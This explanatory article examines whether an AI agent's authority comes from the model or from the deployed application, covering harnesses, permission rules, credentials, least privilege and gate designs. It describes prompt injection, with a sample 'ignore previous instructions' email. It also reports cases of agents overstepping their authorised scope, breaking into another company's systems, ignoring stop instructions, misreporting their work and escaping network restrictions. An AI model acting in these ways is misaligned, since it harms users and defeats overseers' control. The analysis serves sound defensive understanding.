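# Where an AI agent's authority to act comes from: the model or the deployed application

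## How an AI agent comes to be able to act

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. With the right connections, for example, an agent can pay an overdue invoice, whereas a chatbot can explain how to pay it. There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, gives a working description of an agent as a system with some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The agents that companies are now adopting mostly run on large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text.

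An AI agent produces text, which can move money or otherwise affect the world only through other software. That software uses accounts and permissions that people have set up, so people disagree about where the agent's authority to act comes from.

### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four components. The model is the trained system that processes the input and determines what to say or do next. The harness supplies the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. Tools are the services and applications the model can use, such as email or a calendar. The environment is where the agent runs, and the files, websites and systems it can access there.

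Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model can read a photographed receipt without help, but it cannot file the claim unless somebody has given it a tool for the company's expense system. The harness might contain an instruction to flag any amount over a hundred dollars. The environment matters too, since the agent has access to different data on a laptop inside the company network than on a personal phone.

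Researchers have a more compact notation. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark of how office agents respond to harmful requests that arrive after a run of harmless ones, write an agentic system as

$$S = (M, H, E),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness and $E$ the environment. Tools have no letter of their own. The harness determines which tools the model can call and in what format, and the files or databases that those tools change belong to the environment. In this wider sense the harness is all the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, checks the actions it proposes and carries them out.

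A deployed application is a product in use, made up of a model and its harness, tools, credentials, approval rules and environment. The deployer is the organisation that puts the application into use and chooses its tools and permissions. One model can be part of many deployed applications at once, such as a chat service and a payment system.

### One tool call, step by step

Before the model produces anything, the harness sends it the employee's request and a list of the available tools. Each entry on the list has a schema that specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The model never receives the tool's code.

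The model then writes a request, a structured block of text with the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Here it might contain the name of an expense-submission tool, with a vendor, an amount and a category. Nothing has happened in the expense system yet. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI describes the same sequence for its own products, in which the code runs on the application's side.

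The harness then checks the request's format and applies its permission rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the harness looks first for a rule that denies the action, then for one that requires it to ask a human, then for one that allows it. The first match applies, so a narrow rule allowing an action cannot override a broad rule denying it. Anthropic's chat applications offer a similar choice for each action (always allow, needs approval, or block), so a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation. If the harness blocks a request, the model receives a refusal as its next input and can continue from there.

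A request that passes still needs a credential (a password, key or token) that shows the outside system whose account the request comes from. In one hosted arrangement, Anthropic keeps access tokens in a secure vault. A proxy, a program between the agent and the outside service, fetches the right token and makes the call, so the harness never receives the token. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes simpler set-ups that run the agent and its code alongside the credentials. This leaves the credentials more exposed, because code that can read one can use it for calls the harness never checked.

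Credentials can also carry limits. In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, has a payroll agent. Each month the human resources director issues the agent a credential for that pay cycle only, which sets the employee records it may open and the largest bank transfer it may make. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

The outside system then carries out the request or refuses it. The party that runs the system, such as an employer's finance department, a bank or a cloud host, is the resource owner, and it decides what each credential can do there. In Anthropic's example, the expense system might flag the hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. That refusal comes from outside the agent, so it can happen even if the model filled in the form perfectly and the harness approved it.

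Finally, the result returns to the model as new text in the conversation. The model might then propose fetching the company's expense policy, and ask the employee first. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else stops it. In the notation of Bisconti and colleagues, the environment at turn $t$ is in state $s_t$. The harness builds an observation $o_t$ from that state and the history so far, and the model outputs an action request $a_t$. The harness then checks the request and executes it if the rules permit, which moves the environment to $s_{t+1}$. If the request fails the check, the environment doesn't change.

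For some tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code, Anthropic executes the request on its own servers, sometimes several times, before the developer's application gets a reply. The model still only produces the request, but the company that trained it also operates part of the harness, so the division between model and application does not always separate two companies. A short list of tools is also a very poor guide to what a computer-use agent can affect, because its main tool is a whole computer with a browser. As IMDA points out, such an agent can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing.

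The same model carries different risks in different products because each product gives it different tools and access. A model with no tool for writing files cannot corrupt them, and a model confined to one folder cannot damage files outside it. A model with a full command line poses a different risk from one with a few narrow file tools. Bisconti and colleagues deliberately kept their harness small, with tools to list, read and write files in a sandbox cut off from the network. The nine models they tested still made the unsafe change in 44.4% of the scored cases overall.

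### Capability, propensity, permission and reach

People often describe what an agent "can" do without saying which of four things they mean.

Capability is what a model can do when it has suitable tools. A model that reads receipts accurately and completes the form correctly has the capability to file expenses, whether or not any product lets it. Propensity is how often a model takes a given kind of action when it is able to, such as filing a doubtful claim without asking. Action authority is the set of actions an agent is allowed to take in a given deployed application, which might include only submitting claims under a certain amount. Reachable actions are everything the agent could do there, including through access nobody meant to give it. For example, if the agent can control the browser on an employee's laptop, and the laptop has an open session with the payroll system, the agent can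 reach payroll.

Testers who confuse capability with propensity can misread a result. Bisconti and colleagues distinguish a capability failure, in which the agent calls the wrong tool, misreads the file or writes invalid content, from a safety failure, in which it operates the environment competently and brings about a harmful state. Because a model that seldom does harm may just be bad at using its tools, they consider a low rate of unsafe outcomes hard to interpret without a measure of how well the system does harmless work.

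In ordinary software, an AI agent may be able to do things it isn't permitted to do, even when the model doesn't misbehave. For example, a Claude Code user can forbid commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository. The rule checks the text of the command, so it misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program." The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code similarly notes that the built-in file tools and the command line can access the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

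This difficulty is older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, considered how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. One must check O'Hara's present access, then whether O'Hara may change the file's access settings, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. An agent that can edit its own configuration raises the same regress. An agent may also have permission for an action it cannot carry out, as when the harness allows a payment but the bank has cancelled the credential.

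### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can write to it, and an agent confined to a sandbox has a smaller action-space than one connected to outside services. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to pursue its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely a human is involved. Human involvement can range from approving every action to auditing the record after the agent completes the task.

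The two vary independently, as IMDA illustrates with a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files; needs approval to read any one of them; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write files or use outside systems | Browses, writes code, runs tests and releases the result on its own |

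IMDA also calls an agent's action-space its "authority" or "capabilities". But a capability, as defined earlier, comes with the model in every product, while an action-space belongs to one configuration and changes when the deployer adds or removes a tool.

In a case from the same guidance, a deployer adjusts both. Dayos, an enterprise software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must sign off before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The sign-off rule reduces the agent's autonomy, and the exclusion removes some actions entirely. UT Austin teaches a closely related distinction between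 what any agent can touch and when it must ask.

### Enforced and instructed limits

A deployer can impose the same restriction in two ways. In Anthropic's expense example, the harness includes an instruction that the model must never submit a claim without the user's confirmation. This is an instructed limit, a restriction stated to the model in words, and it holds only if the model follows it. The deployer could instead set an enforced limit by marking the submission tool "needs approval", so that the harness holds back every submission until a human agrees, whatever the model proposes.

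In Anthropic's Claude Code, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Written instructions influence what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. IMDA advises deployers to prefer system-level controls for higher-risk actions, because a model may "forget" a restriction in its prompt or an attacker may get around it. It makes an exception for risks that fixed rules capture poorly, such as harmful content, where a model-based safeguard can work best.

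An enforced limit can still miss actions it was meant to stop. The harness applies the `git push` rule every time a command matches it, but the rule matches too few commands. An enforced limit also doesn't have to be a fixed rule. In one mode of Claude Code, a classifier, itself a trained system, reviews proposed actions in place of the user. Its refusals bind the model, but it may misjudge which actions to refuse.

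### Three terms from computer security

Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 as one of eight design principles, arguing that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. IMDA applies it to agents with the example of a coding assistant that may not need a general web search tool because it already has current software documentation.

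A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and uses the wrong one. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form. The compiler's operators had given it permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory, and when a user named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it because it had no way to keep the user's authority separate from its own.

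Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in content an agent has to process. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox where one email contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and a vulnerable model might comply.

An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because the attacker gives the order and the user provides the access to the mailbox. Its position is arguably worse, since the user's request, the deployer's instructions and the hostile email all reach the model as input to the same process. Least privilege doesn't stop the model from following the email, but it limits the consequences, because an agent that cannot send messages cannot forward any.

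### The question and three answers

When an agent makes a payment it should not have made, the model proposed the payment, the harness let it through, and the bank accepted a credential that somebody had issued. People disagree about where the authority for the payment came from. Many security specialists and auditors say it came from the deployed application, because the product's tools, credentials and approval rules determine which proposals can become actions. Others emphasise the model, because, within the agent's access, the model's behaviour determines whether the agent respects limits that exist only in words. A third view is that authority starts with the users and resource owners who delegate it, and an application can only pass on or narrow what they have granted.

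## The case that authority belongs to the deployed application

People who place authority in the deployed application accept that the model chooses what to propose. But they argue that the application, not the model, supplies the tools, credentials and rules that turn a proposal into an action, such as a payment, so no one can tell what a model is allowed to do without knowing which application it is in.

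### What a model doesn't know

Part of the argument comes from a debate about chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety make no sense until someone specifies the context in which the model is used. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and they need to click a link, but a colleague could send exactly the same text. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any email.

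A model also doesn't know whether the essay it is writing is a student's homework, or whether the person in a requested intimate image has consented. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual images as an exception to their argument, then corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that the argument applied to them too. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. The defences against phishing, for example, would be email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

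They focus mainly on misuse and think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection. They want models to refuse to produce content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material, and they don't call red teaming (testing by simulated attack) or alignment work useless. O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong at the model level.

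The essay is about safety, and applying it to authority takes a further argument. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a $4,000 invoice. Its authority to do so depends on whether the supplier is on the approved list, whether somebody has already paid, and whether the employee who asked is allowed to spend that much. These facts are in the company's systems, not in the invoice, and software outside the model can check them.

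The application has a better source of facts than the model, even when the model has plenty of information. A harness can send the model the same facts, and an agent with search tools can look them up. An agent therefore often has much more context than the chatbots Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, which makes their argument weaker when applied to agents. But those facts reach the model as text that somebody else may have written. A forged email about the finance director's approval looks to the model much like a real one, whereas a payment system can look for the approval in its own records.

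### Privileges and the level of risk

Security agencies reach a similar position by applying ordinary access-control practice. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that the privileges an organisation assigns to agents "directly determine the level of risk" they can introduce. They added that lapses in managing privileges can make the impact of a buggy agent catastrophic instead of minor.

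In one of their scenarios, an organisation reduces friction by giving a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when the agent goes live. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all that access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with more privileges to misuse.

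In another scenario, an agent that installs software patches can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is not in the privileged IT group. A more suspicious model might have refused. But if the agent had been able to write only to the folders that patches need, it could not have deleted the logs even if the model had tried.

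The advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is mostly about the application. They want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They want organisations to stop agents changing their own privileges and to check authority at each request, because an agent that relies on a decision made at start-up may use a permission it no longer has. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

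These scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how harm could happen but not how often it does. The guidance also discusses behaviour at length. It warns that an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts, and that agents may bypass instructions to pursue their objectives. The claim about privileges is therefore best read as being about how much harm an agent can do, because the likelihood of harm still depends partly on the model.

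### Autonomy as a design decision

Deployers also choose how often an agent must involve a person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and environment. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without user involvement. They distinguish it from agency, which grows with the agent's tools, much as IMDA separates autonomy from action-space.

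They describe five levels by the role that the user plays:

| Level | User's role | What happens when the user asks for a research report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and runs the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and feedback |
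| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or needs sign-off, for example at a login page |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes alone; the user can watch the logs or switch it off |

The model, tools and environment are the same in every row. A very capable agent can operate at level 1, and a weak one can operate at level 5 on a simple task. Feng and colleagues therefore think that capability benchmarks alone cannot show how autonomous an agent is, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on them. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (including the model, prompts and tools) in one environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the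 certificate would lapse and the developer would have to reapply.

Other work also separates ability from permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assigns each system an "allowed autonomy level", which records what an organisation authorises it to do in deployment, regardless of what it is technically able to do. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, describes a machine that can work on its own in a warehouse. Its abilities don't change when it moves to a care home, but its permission to work alone there has to come from something other than those abilities.

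Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) describe *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding whether to deploy an agent. They observe that the same language model can support a read-only assistant or an agent that changes operational records, and that evaluating the model cannot justify either deployment. In their example of a fictional bank, an assistant may read accounts and prepare payments, but the client approves each payment in the bank's own interface. Each approval covers the exact payee, amount, currency and date, and changing any of these requires a new approval. They have not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

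The argument that autonomy is a design decision is strongest when the harness enforces the design, as the bank's does. It is weaker when the model has to notice that it should ask. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer may instruct an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but the agent may not reliably recognise which actions those are. The restraint of a level-4 agent that relies on such an instruction therefore depends on its model. Feng and colleagues also worry that users who lose interest will approve whatever they see, which would leave the agent nominally at level 4 but close to level 5 in practice.

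### A gate between proposal and action

Two papers from 2026 turn the separation into rules that software can apply. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) argue that agents merge the decision to propose an action with the decision to authorise it. An agent often holds credentials that work for a whole session, so an attacker who can influence what the model proposes doesn't need to break any access check. Their system puts a gate between the agent and its tools. The model still selects actions, but the gate treats each one as a request from an untrusted party.

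Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a bank transaction record, and the model, after reading it, proposes to send money to the attacker. The request states a purpose, such as paying a bill. The gate issues a signed token only if the request meets every one of these conditions:

- The system has not confined the agent to a sandbox for earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
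- Sensitive values have an acceptable source.
- The policy allows the stated purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds the permissions that this one depends on.
- The new permission would not create a forbidden combination with others.

In the example banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The recipient must be supported by trusted material, such as the user's own request. Here the recipient appears only in the transaction record, so the gate rejects the request even though its stated purpose is permitted. If the request had passed, a separate gateway would have checked the token again before forwarding the call.

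The trust score can change an agent's authority while the model stays the same. By default an agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal or abnormal result cuts its score by 30%. A single refusal takes it to 0.56. The example policy requires 0.8 for payments, so the agent can no longer make them.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the gate with two OpenAI models on AgentDojo (949 attack cases across banking, travel, Slack and office work) and InjecAgent (1,054 attack cases). The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's planted objective.

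| Benchmark and model | Attack success without the gate | Attack success with the gate | Drop in ordinary tasks completed, with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

These results are good evidence that a check outside the model can stop most attacks that succeed against the model itself. They are weaker evidence of how well the gate would work in a company. Each figure comes from a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the policies before testing, but they wrote them from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks, and a real deployer cannot see its users' requests in advance. The gate also sometimes blocks legitimate work, as the last column shows.

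The two models had different results even though they ran behind the same gate. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the agent to write something, which a gate on tools cannot stop. Others used a value that the policy did not protect or a source that it did not label as untrusted. Where the policy had such gaps, the outcome still depended on what the model proposed.

### Authority that changes when the model doesn't

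Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, is concerned with how much authority an agent should have at a given moment. The person or organisation for whom the agent acts sets a ceiling. The agent's action authority at time $t$, which Shajari calls effective authority, can never be wider than the ceiling:

$$A_{\text{eff}}(t) \preceq A_{\text{ceiling}}$$

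The symbol $\preceq$ means "no more permissive than, in any respect", covering things like permitted actions, spending limits and approval requirements. Within the ceiling, a policy sets the current level according to conditions and to the evidence that still applies to them. A particular request $q$ can then go forward for execution only if two conditions hold (in slightly simplified notation):

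$$\text{Authorize}(q,t)=\text{Permit} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Feasible}(q,t)$$

This separates approval of one request from the agent's general authority, and both from whether the request is technically possible. Being able to make a request never gives the agent permission to make it. For example, a trading agent's effective authority might include placing orders of up to $10,000. If an $8,000 order also needs clearance from the compliance team and the team withdraws that clearance, the system denies the order, but the agent's general authority stays the same. An order with every permission may still be infeasible because the account lacks the funds.

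Authority can also shrink when nothing about the agent changes. If the tests that justified live trading assumed a normal market, they no longer apply during a severe disruption. The policy might then require human approval for every order, or restrict the agent to recommendations. Shajari also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the system approved an order under version 41 and the limits tighten while the order waits in a queue, a final check under version 42 rejects it.

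The model still matters in this scheme, because evidence about it is one of the inputs to the agent's authority. If the deployer swaps in a model that nobody has assessed, the old test results may stop counting and the agent may lose its authority to trade live. But a better model doesn't automatically give the agent more authority. Somebody has to produce the evidence, and the policy has to grant the authority, up to a ceiling that the model did not set. Shajari has tested the approach only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker, so for now it is more useful as a clear statement of the distinction than as proof that the controls work.

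### One model in three products

An example with invented figures shows why people who hold this view care so much about configuration. Suppose three products use the same model, and one in every 1,000 of its proposals is wrong.

Product A is a chat service with no tools.

Product B proposes 2,000 refunds a day. Software outside the model caps each refund at $100 and the day's total at $5,000. Ordinary refunds average $2, so a normal day's total is about $4,000, which is under the daily cap. This example assumes that every wrong refund is for the full $100.

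Product C makes 200 payments a day, averaging $10,000 each, from an account that holds $3 million. It has no cap on a single payment or on the day's total. Assume that wrong payments are of average size and that nobody recovers money lost in any of the products.

Let $n$ be the number of proposals a day, $p$ the share that are wrong and $L$ the average loss from a wrong one. Let $c$ be the cap on one action, $D$ the daily cap and $F$ the money in the account. Then

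$$\text{expected loss} = n\,p\,L, \qquad \text{maximum loss} = \min(n\,c,\; D,\; F),$$

leaving out any cap that a product doesn't have. For B, the expected loss is $2{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 100 = 200$ dollars a day. For C it is $200 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}000$ dollars, from about one wrong payment every five working days.

| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected daily loss, 1 error in 1,000 | $0 | $200 | $2,000 |
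| Expected daily loss, 1 error in 10,000 | $0 | $20 | $200 |
| Maximum daily loss, at either error rate | $0 | $5,000 | $3,000,000 |

Making the model ten times more accurate cuts the expected loss tenfold but doesn't change the maximum loss, because $p$ appears only in the first formula. The maximum depends on the caps and the balance, which the deployer or the resource owner sets. Without its daily ceiling, for example, Product B could lose up to $200,000 in a day with the same model.

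The better model is still worth having, since it would save about $657,000 a year if Product C pays out every day. Whether the maximum loss deserves as much attention depends on how errors arise. If they are independent, Product B will practically never produce the 50 wrong refunds needed to lose $5,000 in a day. But a single instruction planted in a refund policy that the agent consults every time could make every proposal wrong. The error rate in ordinary use doesn't measure how likely that is. Product C is even more exposed because one payment with the wrong amount could empty the account.

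Product C ordinarily handles about $2 million a day, so its deployer cannot set a daily cap much below that without blocking legitimate payments. A list of approved payees would probably help more, because it restricts where the money can go.

### What the argument assumes

The figures in the last row hold only if every action passes through the check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao explicitly assume that an attacker cannot bypass the check and that the policy is correct. Nobody seriously disputes that the argument needs the first assumption, but people disagree about how often it holds. It is plausible for a refund agent with one narrow tool, but much less so for an agent with a command line, as the `git push` example showed.

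The argument also assumes that the agent can reach no other credentials. If Product B's agent runs on a server that holds a key to the company's main payment account, the $5,000 ceiling applies only to the refund tool. This is the most disputed premise in practice, because agents have exceeded their limits in past incidents. A defender can reply that the stray key is part of the deployed application, so the fault still lies there. That is a fair reply about who should fix the problem, but it still means that the written permissions did not describe what the agent could do.

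Finally, the zeros for Product A are correct only if no person acts on the model's advice. Suppose a clerk asks the chatbot whether a $10,000 invoice is genuine, and pays it because the chatbot wrongly says yes. The company loses as much as it would from an average wrong payment in Product C. Cuneo and colleagues accept that recommendations can have consequential effects even when the agent executes nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude reliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and agree that it makes sense to study models to understand that kind of harm. The premise is therefore false as a general claim about products. The claim about authority still holds, because the clerk had the authority to pay and the chatbot did not, but Product A's maximum of zero covers only what the agent does itself.

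## The case that safe action depends on the model

Spending caps and lists of approved payees stop some bad payments, but not those that satisfy the rules. Most of what an agent does satisfies the rules. People who emphasise the model focus mainly on these permitted actions, because the model largely determines which of them the agent takes and how well it carries them out. They also point out that a model can do harm without any tools, when a person acts on what it writes.

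### Where a safety measure works best

Cullen O'Keefe replied to *AI safety is not a model property* in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*, in May 2024. He accepted some of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not the general claim. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system around it or the setting in which people use it. He said that finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help.

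This is a modest position, and it leaves open which measures belong in the model. A reasonable test is whether a fixed rule can capture the judgement that an action requires. When an agent answers customers' emails, software outside the model can restrict whom the agent writes to and how many messages it sends. But whether a reply misleads a customer about a refund deadline depends on the wording, which a list of permitted recipients doesn't check. A deployer could add a classifier that reads each reply before it is sent, but the classifier would make mistakes too. Checks on invoices mostly avoid this problem because they can use the company's records.

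Some evidence suggests that developers can change how often a model oversteps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, describes a test that the company built after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. However, OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out one kind of unauthorised attack in simulation.

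Defenders of the application view can accept most of this. Narayanan and Kapoor already want models to refuse some requests in every context. Defenders could add that 48% isn't the rate in any product, because OpenAI measured Sol without its production safeguards. The two sides would still disagree about where additional safety work should go. I don't think that question has a general answer, because it depends on the action.

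### One change, many products

OpenAI planned to bring Astra to four ChatGPT plans, its API and Amazon's cloud within days of launch. The coding agent Devin got the new model in its own harness on launch day. A change in the model's behaviour therefore reaches many products at about the same time. Permissions don't spread this way, because each deployer has to set its own.

There are signs that deployers often set agents' permissions badly. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent, ended up exposing user data* cites SailPoint research in which 39% of respondents said agents had accessed unauthorised systems and 33% said they had accessed inappropriate data. In Okta research from August 2025, 78% of security leaders named access and permissions for "non-human identities" as their main security concern. Both companies sell access-management software. The claim that permissions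 vary widely between deployers is plausible, but neither survey measured that variation.

How much the unevenness matters depends on how many deployers would install a good control if they could. The tests by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao allow a rough calculation. Let $s_0$ be the attack success rate of the older model (GPT-4o) with no gate, $s_1$ the rate of the newer model (GPT-5.4) with no gate, and $s_g$ the rate of the older model behind the gate. If a share $a$ of deployers installs the gate and the rest do nothing, the average attack success rate is

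$$(1-a)\,s_0 + a\,s_g.$$

This equals $s_1$, the result of moving every deployer to the newer model, when

$$a^* = \frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0 - s_g}.$$

On AgentDojo, $a^* = (45.63 - 33.23)/(45.63 - 5.09)$, or about 31%. On InjecAgent, it is $(23.24 - 11.95)/(23.24 - 8.63)$, or about 77%. So if half of all deployers installed the gate, it would prevent more AgentDojo attacks than upgrading the model for everyone would, but fewer InjecAgent attacks.

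These figures are very rough, because the calculation assumes that all deployers face the same attacks and would all upgrade. GPT-5.4 is also a general successor to GPT-4o, so the comparison may understate what a developer could achieve by training specifically against these attacks. The deployers most likely to install a gate are probably the careful ones, who were less exposed to begin with. Still, the calculation shows that the argument from reach can be right even when the control outside the model is much stronger wherever deployers use it. The two can be combined, and the newer model behind the gate did best.

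The application side has two replies. First, a mistake in the model spreads as widely as an improvement, whereas a badly set permission affects one deployer. Second, model developers aren't the only ones whose changes spread widely. OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, alongside Astra, and a safer default there would also have reached every Codex user. A bank that refuses certain payments does so for every agent that connects to it. I find the second reply more convincing because it shows that any supplier of a shared component has this advantage, not only the model developer.

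### Limits that exist only in words

Limits given to an agent as instructions sometimes fail. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an experimental agent control of her personal computer. It nearly wiped out her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Requiring her approval for every deletion would have prevented this.

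OpenAI met the same problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work. Mint adds that it sometimes used external tools when doing so was unsafe.

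The tests also pointed to a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before completing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. Trying another route is useful when a web page fails to load, but it is a problem when the obstacle is a missing permission. A model that gets better at pushing through obstacles may therefore get worse at staying within its permitted scope.

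This is fairly strong evidence that a developer regards propensity as decisive for some releases. OpenAI expected to deploy the model itself in ChatGPT and Codex, so it could have tightened the harness and released the model anyway. But the model was meant to do complex work with little human help, and frequent approval requests would probably have removed much of its value. The public accounts leave out how often the model went out of scope, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

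Defenders of the application view reply that anyone who cares about a limit should enforce it, and OpenAI has done this too. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company then paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). So the developer with the most control over how these models behave didn't rely on better behaviour alone.

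The reply works well for limits that software can express. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix one failing test and leave the payment module alone. The harness can make the payment folder read-only. But if the programmer also asks the agent not to change anything existing customers rely on, no file permission can enforce that, because the agent has to edit code to do its job and some permitted edits would break the instruction. The deployer can ask a person to review the edits, but the model's honesty still matters, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may approve edits that differ from it. A good harness reduces this dependence by showing the reviewer the actual changes, much as the fictional bank in Cuneo and colleagues' example shows the client the exact payee and amount.

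OpenAI has since released a successor, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates to 17 November. The reported improvements are mostly in professional work, coding and cost. Bloomberg says the new model's documents follow users' directions more closely, but that concerns the content of slides and spreadsheets. Neither outlet gives results for the scope and disclosure problems that stopped GPT-6.1, so the release is weak evidence that OpenAI has solved them.

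### Safeguards tied to capability

Developers' safety policies also start from the model. OpenAI's framework rates a model by what it could do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and a higher rating brings stronger safeguards. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Mint, a model with this rating could, with proper tools and access, find new security vulnerabilities and develop a way to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step.

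The November models have these ratings, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report on the launch:

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement (ability to speed up the development of new AI) | High | Below High |

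InfoCity reports that Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach High on self-improvement, and that OpenAI responded to the ratings by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

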